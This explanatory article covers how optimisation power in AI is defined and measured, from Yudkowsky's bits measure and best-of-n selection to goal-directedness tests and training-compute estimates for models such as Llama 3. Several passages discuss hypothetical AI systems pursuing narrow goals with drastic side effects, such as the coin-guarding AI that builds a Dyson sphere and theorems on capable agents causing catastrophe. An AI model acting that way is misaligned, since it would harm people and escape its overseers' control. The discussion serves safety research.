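# What determines how much optimisation power an AI system can apply: compute, algorithms and data

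## What an optimisation process is, and the three inputs of machine learning

Optimisation power is a measure of how far a process pushes the world towards some goal, beyond what would have happened without it. The term comes from theoretical writing on artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2000s. People who forecast AI use it, or ideas close to it, when they ask how capable a system will become if its developers put more into it. Machine learning has three inputs: compute, the amount of arithmetic the computers carry out; algorithms, the methods the arithmetic follows; and data, the material the system learns from. Estimates of how much optimisation power a given amount of each input provides rest on some good measurements and a fair amount of extrapolation.

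### Small targets in large spaces

In *Optimization* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an optimisation process as anything that reliably hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle of any kind, and if only the parts of the air conditioner are shuffled, nearly every result is a Corolla with broken air conditioning. The target is the set of possibilities that rank high on some scale from worse to better. This ranking need not exist in anyone's mind, and for that reason *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a tutorial on the web forum LessWrong, avoids the phrase "preference ordering".

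Natural selection is the oldest example. The possibilities are genomes, ranked by how many copies they leave. Mutation changes genomes at random, but variants that replicate better become common, and later mutations start from them. Shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit, but *Optimization* points out that natural selection did so after a few billion years, by keeping rare lucky accidents and building on them.

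A person planning a journey does something similar in a few minutes. Suppose the way to a friend's house passes ten junctions with three exits each. That makes 59,049 sequences of turns, of which perhaps a handful end at the right door. A traveller who chose exits by rolling dice would almost never arrive. A traveller with a map can search for a route before setting out, so failed attempts take only time. An onlooker who knows the destination may be unable to predict the third turn but can still confidently predict the arrival. In *Optimization*, the practical test for using the word is whether the result is easier to predict from the goal than from the mechanism. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It was much easier to predict that Deep Blue would win than to predict its moves.

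The third example is gradient descent, the method by which nearly all current AI systems learn. The possibilities are settings of the adjustable numbers inside a program, and an error score ranks them. Gradient descent calculates which direction each number should move to lower the score, moves all of them slightly, and repeats.

The concept has no sharp boundary. The 2023 tutorial counts a crater as a very simple optimising system, since whatever lands in it tends to end up near the bottom. *Measuring Optimization Power*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, uses a stricter test. Under it, a coin that always lands heads does not "want" to land heads, because the plain regularity predicts its behaviour as well as a goal would. Selection, planning and gradient descent qualify on either view, so the choice makes little difference here. More importantly, calling evolution or people optimisers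 is an approximation, because neither ranks outcomes consistently. Yudkowsky grants this in an essay in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the record of his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI could improve itself.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. These pieces, called tokens, are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The program turns the tokens so far into numbers, then uses a long series of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, to produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The adjustable numbers in these calculations are called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Parameters start at random values, so the model's first predictions are useless.

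Training uses a number, called the loss, to measure how bad a prediction is. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

A toy model with a single parameter, *w*, is enough to show a step of gradient descent. Let the text be "the cat sat on the", let the vocabulary hold only "mat" and "hat", and let the model give "mat" the probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). With *w* at 0, *P* is 0.5. The next token turns out to be "mat", so the loss is 0.69. For this model the slope of the loss with respect to *w* equals *P* − 1, here −0.5. A negative slope means that raising *w* lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves *w* against the slope, by an amount that depends on a step size (the "learning rate") which the developers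 choose. With a step size of 1:

| Step | *w* | Probability of "mat" | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.35 | −0.29 |

A real model follows the same procedure for all its parameters at once, with the slopes averaged over a large batch of tokens. If "hat" follows the phrase one time in four in the training text, the average slope becomes *P* − 0.75, and *w* settles where "mat" has a probability of 0.75. The average loss there is 0.56, and further training will not lower it because the text itself is partly unpredictable.

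Pre-training is this procedure applied to an enormous body of text. To predict the next token well, a model has to learn grammar, many facts and some of the regularities of argument. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but not especially good at helping users. If given a question, for example, it may well continue with more questions instead of answering it.

Developers then change the parameters again in post-training. They typically train the model on examples of good replies. They also have the model produce replies, score them (by human judgement, by another model, or by an automatic check such as running the code it wrote), and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This second method ranks parameter settings by how well the model's replies score, whereas pre-training ranked them by how well they predicted existing text.

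During inference, when someone uses the finished model, the parameters normally stay fixed. The model takes in a prompt and computes probabilities for the next token, the surrounding software picks a token and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Many current systems write long intermediate working before they answer. In an agent, the software also runs commands the model writes, such as a web search or a test run of a program, and feeds the results back as tokens.

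Training takes far more computation than producing one answer. For large language models, this is because there is so much training text and every token involves so many parameters. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the gap to networks usually needing thousands of passes over each input. That describes large language models poorly, because they generally process most of their pre-training text only once or a few times.

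### Two optimisers

So there are two searches. The training process searches over parameters, and the trained system searches over answers and actions.

In the essay that Hanson and Yudkowsky include, Yudkowsky described the same arrangement in biology. He called human beings "optimized optimizers" because natural selection shaped their brains, which then search for designs themselves. Selection needs hundreds of generations to achieve anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. In AI, the slow process is a training run that takes weeks or months, and the fast one is the trained system answering in seconds or working on a task for hours.

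The two searches can also have different goals. Natural selection favours efficient replicators, but the people it produced care about many things besides leaving descendants. Similarly, a low training loss does not by itself establish what a trained system will steer towards when it runs, so developers have to examine the system to find out.

A trained model may not itself be an optimiser. A chess program that plays out thousands of lines before moving is searching, and so is a system that writes twenty proofs and keeps the one that passes a checker. But a model that gives a one-word answer after a single pass through its parameters may only be applying a rule that training found, in which case most of the search took place months earlier. A measure based on outcomes scores a right answer the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which process produced the answer. *Measuring Optimization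 Power* has a similar puzzle about Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimisation once, when they built it, yet the machine still had to search in every game. An estimate of what an AI system can do has to account for both the search done while building it and the search it does when it runs.

Yudkowsky observes that a cat's brain learns throughout the cat's life, but the learning disappears when the cat dies, so cat brains have had little cumulative effect on the world. Humans can accumulate results through language and writing. A language model with fixed parameters is more like the cat, because what it works out in one session is lost unless somebody saves it as notes for later sessions or adds it to the training data of a later model.

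### Compute, algorithms and data

Ben Buchanan (2020) coined the label "AI triad" for the three inputs in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He summarised the field for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He said computer scientists had long used this three-part division.

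The CSET paper illustrates these three inputs with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. For data, the engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. The algorithm was a next-word predictor with about 175 billion parameters. For compute, they ran high-performance machines for days. Deep Blue, by contrast, drew heavily on knowledge that chess grandmasters had supplied in advance. In machine learning, developers mostly rely on the training process to find such knowledge.

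The three inputs are not equally easy to measure. Compute has a natural unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Transformative AI and Compute* likens a number of operations to a distance, since the duration of a training run depends on the hardware just as the duration of a trip depends on the vehicle. By convention, the count usually covers only the final training run and leaves out the earlier trial runs. Data has a rough unit in tokens, although a token of a physics textbook and a token of spam are plainly not equally useful. Algorithms have no unit, so researchers mostly express an improvement as the compute it saves. The 2021 introduction calls compute probably the easiest of the inputs to quantify. Some of its prominence in forecasts may come from that convenience rather than from its importance.

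The inputs also affect one another. More parameters mean more arithmetic for every token, and a better algorithm can extract more from the same text. Much of the data is itself the product of earlier optimisation. Somebody had to search for every proof, recipe and working program in the training text, and a model that learns from them starts with the results. Readers of *Optimization* raised a similar problem about people, noting that someone with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard might build a motor vehicle, while the same person on a desert island might manage only a litter. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation processes instead of optimisers, because a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and no single crew deserves all the credit.

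### Effort and power

Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that a programmer's lines of code should be counted as lines spent, not lines produced. Memory and processing power are also resources spent. *Optimization* measures what they achieve by how unlikely a random choice would be to produce an equally good outcome. On this view, intelligence is achievement relative to the resources used.

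Two travellers could plan the journey differently. One traces all 59,049 sequences of turns on paper and picks the best. The other glances at the map, considers ten sequences, and picks the same one. Both reach the same door by the same route, so the outcome shows equal optimisation power, but the first traveller spent nearly six thousand times the optimisation effort. We measure effort from the inputs and power from the outcome, and efficiency links the two. One reader of the essay noticed that if effort isn't counted, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search.

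Writers on AI have used "optimisation power" both for the effort that goes into a process and for a property of its outcome. In a June 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote of "optimization power in, and optimized products out", which puts power on the input side. By October, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, he treated it as a property of the outcome. One reader commented there that they had thought sloppily about power and effort "for years". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the phrase to a much wider audience in the first sense. In his account of how fast a machine's intelligence might grow, optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) reports following up every reference in the book's index without finding a proper definition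 of the term.

Confusing effort with power affects forecasts. A tenfold increase in training compute is a tenfold increase in effort, but it could add a lot of power or none. In the toy model, once the probability of "mat" has settled at 0.75, running ten times as many steps of gradient descent doesn't change the predictions.

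## How optimisation power is defined and measured

### Bits of improbability

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky scores an outcome without counting anything that went into it. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a default distribution, meaning the probabilities those outcomes would have if the optimiser did nothing. The optimisation power of reaching an outcome *x* is then

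OP(*x*) = −log2 P(an outcome at least as good as *x*),

where P comes from the default distribution. Take eight equally likely outcomes and a process that reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so P is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. For the traveller with ten junctions ahead, suppose three of the 59,049 sequences of turns end at the right door. Dice would then succeed once in 19,683 journeys, so arriving is worth 14.3 bits.

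The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since shuffling the letters of a book until they made a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion attempts. The logarithm also makes independent achievements add up. A machine that perfectly solves two separate eight-state puzzles does something with a default chance of 1 in 64, which is 3 + 3 = 6 bits. One reader of the essay found this odd, since the machine seems no stronger after the second puzzle than after the first, and proposed distinguishing the bits exerted on a particular occasion from the average a system can be expected to exert per occasion. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, also takes an average when an action's result is uncertain.

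The score can also be read as how surprised an observer would be by such a good result if they believed no optimiser was present. But a surprising result isn't necessarily evidence for an optimiser. Another reader pointed out that if any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

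### The best of n draws

The simplest optimiser draws *n* outcomes at random from the default and keeps the best. Developers do this with language models when they sample several answers and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. With 1,024 draws, the best outcome is about a one-in-a-thousand result, worth slightly more than 10 bits on average.

For any single draw, let *V* be the default chance of doing at least as well. If there are no ties, *V* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so −ln *V* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The best of *n* draws has the largest −ln *V*, which averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For 1,024 draws, this sum is 7.51 nats (natural-logarithm units), or 10.8 bits after dividing by ln 2.

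Papers on language models usually report a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the log of the ratio of an outcome's probability under the new process to its probability under the default, averaged over the outcomes the new process produces. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same exponential variables to show that, for continuous scores, the divergence of best-of-*n* from the default is exactly ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. With 1,024 draws, that is 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits.

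| Draws | Average optimisation power (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

Most of the gap between the columns exists before any selection takes place. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits because it usually beats some of the possible outcomes, while its KL divergence is zero because the distribution has not changed. The other 0.83 bits arise because best-of-*n* does not select evenly from a fixed top slice of outcomes. A process that selected evenly from the top 1/1,024 would average 11.44 bits and have a KL divergence of exactly 10, a gap of 1.44. Best-of-1,024 misses that slice in about 37% of runs and lands deep inside it in others. This spread makes the new distribution less different from the default than its average score suggests.

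Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is in general only an upper bound, a limit overlooked in many papers. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which is preferred. Selection can at most make the preferred output certain, a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula keeps growing with the number of samples, *n*. The formula is nearly right when no single output is likely enough to turn up twice among the samples, as with long pieces of text.

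In the lower rows of the table, each doubling of the draws adds one bit. Reaching a hundred bits by blind search would therefore take around 10^30 draws, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need longer than the age of the universe. Reaching such outcomes takes a better method of search. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and only one correct setting. If a single lamp lights only when all 100 switches are right, a searcher can only guess. Giving each switch its own lamp lets the searcher set the panel in 100 steps. The outcome is worth 100 bits either way, but the second search is much faster because every trial gives information about what to try next.

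More bits of optimisation may raise the average score only slightly. Mroueh shows that when scores have tails no fatter than a bell curve's, the average improvement cannot exceed σ√(2 × KL), where σ is the spread of the default scores and KL is the divergence in nats. For 1,024 draws, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and a further 1,024-fold increase in draws raises it only to 5.1. Mroueh also finds that when the scoring program overrates some answers, the gain in what people want is even smaller.

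### A song, a password and a coin

Readers of the 2008 essay tested the measure on cases where it seemed to give the wrong answer. One case compares two programs that must each output ten million bits. The first must produce a string with no two neighbouring bits alike. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second must produce a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so the song scores fewer bits, even though writing a good song is hard and a few lines of code can produce the alternating string.

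Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string only looks easy because a human sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the work of finding it. Someone who had to try strings at random, with a tester that returned only yes or no, would find it the harder problem. He suggested treating "impressiveness" as a more complicated notion built on optimisation power. This is consistent, but it means the raw score does not measure difficulty for any searcher that can reason about the problem. The score also changes if the default outcomes are generated by random short programs instead of random bits. A 200-bit program that prints the alternating string then gives it a default probability of at least about 2^−200, so its score falls from ten million bits to at most about 200.

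Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Nobody in the thread replied to this objection, though the distinction between a system and its inputs answers much of it. A random password of ten lower-case letters and digits takes 51.7 bits to guess. The idiot received the result of that search without doing any of it, much as a language model receives the results of other people's searches in its training text. Yudkowsky told a reader who raised wealth and power that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation in an arbitrary domain.

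The third case is an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery that captures a star's whole output, to power endless checks that the coin is really gone. Tails had a default probability of one half, so the AI scores slightly less than 1 bit. Nobody answered this case either, but an example in the essay has the same result. A single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and forcing it to the right setting counts as one bit. The measure depends on how narrow the target is, not on the stakes or the side effects. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about what an AI might do to the world, because the coin-guarding AI would have one of the lowest scores despite being one of the most consequential systems ever built.

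### The default, the cost and the terrain

As in the song example, the score depends heavily on the default distribution, and sometimes a trivial change in the space of possibilities changes it enormously. One reader considered searching for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome, and noted that it hardly matters whether the search covers programs under one gigabyte or under ten. But if every program in the space counts equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same answer.

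In the 2023 discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, critics questioned how to set the default for actions in the physical world. A sensible default should reflect that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but one commenter argued that working out which outcomes were likely anyway is nearly the whole problem the measure was supposed to solve. Another complained that someone who knew exactly how a machine worked would find no outcome surprising, so nothing would count as an optimiser. A defender answered that surprise is measured from the viewpoint of a hypothetical observer who believes no optimiser is present, so understanding the machine doesn't lower its score. A commenter on the follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures*, objected that building this default means forgetting the agent while keeping the rest of one's picture of the world, which requires already knowing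 where the agent is.

This objection is strong for open-ended action but weak for best-of-*n*. When developers keep the best of 1,024 answers from a model, the default is that model's ordinary output, which they can sample as often as they like. It is legitimate to choose a default that already contains some intelligence, and people do so without noticing. Yudkowsky observed that a solution any human would find obvious seems probable to a human, so people give no credit for producing it. He thought this was one reason people kept saying AI had made no progress.

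The measure also leaves out the resources the search uses. Readers in 2008 wanted to see the number of trials, the time taken or the money spent, which are the usual ways to compare search methods. The measure also ignores the shape of the search landscape. A climber who always walks uphill will reach the top of a single smooth hill but will get stuck on a minor peak in a mountain range. If the same small fraction of each landscape is as high as its summit, reaching either summit counts for the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied that the landscape's shape depends on the searcher as well as the problem, since a landscape that traps one searcher may be smooth to another with different moves available. One reader suggested defining power over a whole class of landscapes, so that a climber who can handle mountain ranges would score higher on average.

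### Intelligence as efficiency, or as an average

Yudkowsky judged intelligence relative to the resources used, and on 28 October 2008 he named this idea "efficient cross-domain optimization". *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises it as optimisation power divided by either those resources or the earlier optimisation that went into building the system. "Cross-domain" excludes a program that is superb at chess but useless at everything else. This definition also resolves the bank password puzzle, because a secret that someone hands over counts in the denominator.

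Taken literally, though, the division favours short searches. Bits grow with the logarithm of the number of trials, so blind search gives 1.44 bits per draw for one draw but 0.011 for 1,024. By this measure, the most efficient blind searcher would guess once and stop. Researchers usually compare algorithms on an equal budget, which avoids the problem. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a follow-up post, objected that what counts as a resource depends on the agent's goals, because something is a resource only if using it for one purpose means giving up another. The commenter added that an agent has nothing to save resources for beyond its ultimate goal, so efficiency matters only in the steps towards that goal.

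The post itself mentions that the AI researcher Shane Legg once catalogued 71 definitions of intelligence. His own, which he developed with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), averages over environments much as the reader with the mountain ranges wanted. An agent π acts in every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and collects some expected reward V(π, μ) in each. Its universal intelligence is

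Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth, so success in simple worlds counts most. No default distribution of outcomes is necessary, and a lone password is of little use across so many worlds. But no algorithm can compute K in general, the choice of programming language changes the weights, and the formula puts no price on the agent's computation. An agent that tried everything could score very well.

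### Using utilities instead of rankings

A ranking shows that one outcome is better than another but not by how much. Intuitively, getting the second best of three outcomes is a bigger achievement if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. A utility function can capture this difference by giving each outcome a number, but these numbers have no natural zero or unit. Doubling them all or adding five to each leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

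In 2021, John Wentworth showed that pursuing a goal is mathematically the same as shortening the description of the world in a code designed for that goal. The code gives an outcome with utility *u* a probability proportional to 2^*u*, so each extra point of utility shortens the description by one bit. For outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2, the descriptions take 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits. If the same utilities are written as 0, 2 and 4, the lengths become 4.4, 2.4 and 0.4 bits, and the same improvement from worst to best shortens the description by 4 bits instead of 2. The equivalence is exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the number of bits is just the gain in utility, measured in the same arbitrary unit.

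The 2023 post measures every utility from the worst possible outcome and calculates what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Changing the unit of utility therefore no longer affects the score, but adding an impossible outcome can. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10, the best scores 0.93 bits. Adding a catastrophe with utility −1,000 that cannot happen raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits. The post describes an invented catastrophe as driving the score arbitrarily low, but with the formula as given in the follow-up, the score moves towards Yudkowsky's. An impossible event should not affect the score in either direction. The formula also fails on the example that inspired it, because the second best of three outcomes scores zero however good it is.

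In August 2023, *Optimisation Measures* started from the properties a good measure should have. The measure should vary continuously with its inputs and not depend on the unit or zero of utility. It should be zero when expected utility is unchanged and higher whenever expected utility is higher. The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its possible results. The post proves that any measure with all these properties is expected utility with some choice of zero and unit. One example is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. The last requirement was that the measure be interesting, which ruled out these rescaled versions of expected utility. Because "interesting" has no formal definition, the result strongly discourages the search for such a measure but does not strictly prove that none exists.

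Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the formal conditions. In the post's counterexample, three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the worst or the best outcome with equal chances has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits. Anyone who cares about the utilities should take the first action, but the measure ranks the second higher. Alex Altair, who has worked on the theory of optimisation since 2012, thinks this asks too much of the measure. He sees optimisation as movement up a ranking, and thinks an agent needs utilities only because it must choose between gambles. A commenter on the follow-up questioned the conditions themselves, asking why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should take less optimisation power than a menial job just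 because it may bring in less.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, set out in the same post, drops the averaging condition. It scores an action by the smallest change to the default distribution, measured by KL divergence, that would have produced an equally good expected result. Any further change the action makes counts as wasted motion. In the coin guard example, the post's formula gives 4 bits for cutting the chance of heads from one half to one in a thousand, and 9 bits for cutting it to one in a million. Unlike the original measure, this one gives the guard credit for extra precautions, though it still gives none for the Dyson sphere itself.

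### Measures of goal-directedness

More recent formal work mostly measures how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal predicts its choices than random guessing does. Because a system may pursue a goal badly, the method considers each level of success the system could achieve. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, then picks the level that best fits the observed choices.

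The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Guessing at random gives each move a log-probability of −0.69 nats. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting hypothesis averages −0.50 nats, so the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score. In an experiment in a small grid world with a cliff, enlarging the goal area lowered an optimal player's score for reaching it, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for it.

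Applying this to a large language model is harder. The calculation requires running many alternative behaviours in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be intractable when there are many variables. The result also depends on which variables are chosen. Any system that acts deterministically looks perfectly goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so testing a language model against the text it writes would reveal little.

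*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures goal-directedness in language models with a simpler ratio. It divides how much better than random a model performs on a task by how much better than random it would perform if it used its abilities fully. Suppose random choices build a tower 15 cm high, and the model measures well enough to build one of 18 cm but builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3. Because the ratio adjusts for capability, a less capable model can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

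The researchers gave eight models tasks with three to five simulated blocks, and estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements. Most models scored below 1. Many took enough measurements when finding the height was the whole task, but too few when it was one step in building a tower. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the team had to leave out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's responses, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment shows that a model can have an ability without fully using it. Tests that measure only success can't distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to use it, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns. That paper supplements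 behavioural tests with probes that detect information about the goal in a model's internal activations.

Theorists who study what happens when an AI pursues a slightly wrong goal treat optimisation power as a parameter they can set rather than a quantity they measure. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents it as a number *k*. When *k* is zero, the default distribution of outcomes is unchanged, and as *k* grows, probability concentrates on the outcomes the agent values most. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar parameter for how far an agent's behaviour may depart from choosing uniformly among the available policies. It proves that, unless the description of the goal is astronomically long, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe, while a sufficiently constrained one can still do better than the status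 quo. The number of draws in best-of-*n* is also a parameter of this kind. The theorems establish that a safe range exists, but they don't provide a way to determine the parameter's value for a real system.

### Why frontier models have no score in bits

No one computes Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Doing so would require a ranking of the outcomes the model might bring about and a default distribution over outcomes in a world without it, and nobody has either. Yudkowsky wrote that exact values would be out of reach for the vast majority of real problems, and he offered the idea as a standard to reason with.

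Optimisation power is hard to measure even on a narrow task with an automatic checker. Suppose a model writes a correct two-page proof. If the default is random typing, the proof scores thousands of bits, most of them for correct spelling. An older model is a more sensible default, but we then have to estimate how often it would succeed. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, which corresponds to about 30 bits, the estimate requires billions of attempts. Measuring a large amount of optimisation power by sampling therefore takes as much computation as the blind search used for comparison.

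Developers and evaluators instead measure the share of test problems a model solves, how often judges prefer its answers to another model's, and how long the tasks it completes would take a skilled person. These measures allow comparisons on the same test but don't convert into bits. An improvement from 60% to 80% may be a much bigger step on one exam than on another.

Training loss comes closer to measuring optimisation power. It is already in nats, and it has an obvious default, which is a model that spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that model would have a loss of 11.5 nats per token. If training brings the loss down to 2, the gain is 9.5 nats, or 13.7 bits, per token. However, this gain is in predicting text, which a model can do well without being able to bring about any outcome.

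## Training compute

Training with more compute usually lowers the loss. How far the loss falls, and how much the system's abilities improve, depends on how the developers use that compute. A FLOP count therefore measures optimisation effort directly, but optimisation power only indirectly.

### Counting from the model

The simpler of the two common methods for estimating training compute multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find the slope of the loss. This takes two more multiply-and-add steps per parameter, one to find the slope for the parameter itself and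 one to carry the slope back to the previous layer. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to 6 per token.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The compute that attention needs per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because their models read only about a thousand tokens at a time. By their formula, attention in Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, uses 4% as much compute as the parameters do with 8,192 tokens of text and 67% as much with 131,072. But most training uses short texts, and attention made up only about 2% of the total compute in the pre-training run that the *Beam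 Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the rule uses the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) uses this number in its table of training compute for a dozen open models.

### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Llama 3 405B is a good example for both methods because Meta published unusually full details in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, a type of graphics processor (GPU) made by NVIDIA. Each chip averaged about 400 trillion FLOP/s in the main configuration. NVIDIA lists the H100's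 peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so utilisation was about 40%. Training took 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to Meta's model card.

| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| The same, using NVIDIA's fuller count for each 8,192-token sequence | 2.17 × 10^16 × 1.9 billion sequences | 4.1 × 10^25 |
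| Chips and time | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion | 4.4 × 10^25 |

If restarts and other lost time took up a tenth of the GPU-hours, the last figure drops to 4.0 × 10^25. The two methods agree well but are not fully independent, because engineers calculate utilisation by counting the model's FLOP per step and dividing by the measured time. An error in that count would affect both results.

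An outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model with 32 billion parameters, pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens using 512 H100s for about 9.5 days and then 1,024 for another 35. The first method gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate based only on the chips and dates, assuming Meta's 41% utilisation, would be 1.43 × 10^24, which is 35% too high. Assuming the 18% that the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives for its own run would make the estimate 41% too low. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for a small run on 128 chips, so the range of plausible guesses is wide.

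The errors are larger for closed models, because the developer may disclose neither the parameters and tokens nor the chips and dates. The number format also matters, since an H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million for the cost of training Hailuo 02, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Two closed models whose central estimates differ by a factor of two may well have used the same amount of compute.

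### Memory, bandwidth and failures

Peak speed measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, a computer also needs memory to hold numbers and connections to move them, and the arithmetic stops whenever the next numbers arrive late. Llama 3 405B is too large for one chip, since its parameters fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and an H100 holds 80. Training also has to store gradients and other working numbers. Meta therefore divided the model and the training text among thousands of chips, which had to exchange results constantly. Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on twice as many, then 38% when Meta lengthened the training texts.

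Network capacity is also limited. Meta's engineers could connect chips at full speed within groups of 3,072, but they provided only a seventh of that capacity between groups. They arranged the work to keep the heaviest traffic inside a single server. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company had to train it across several.

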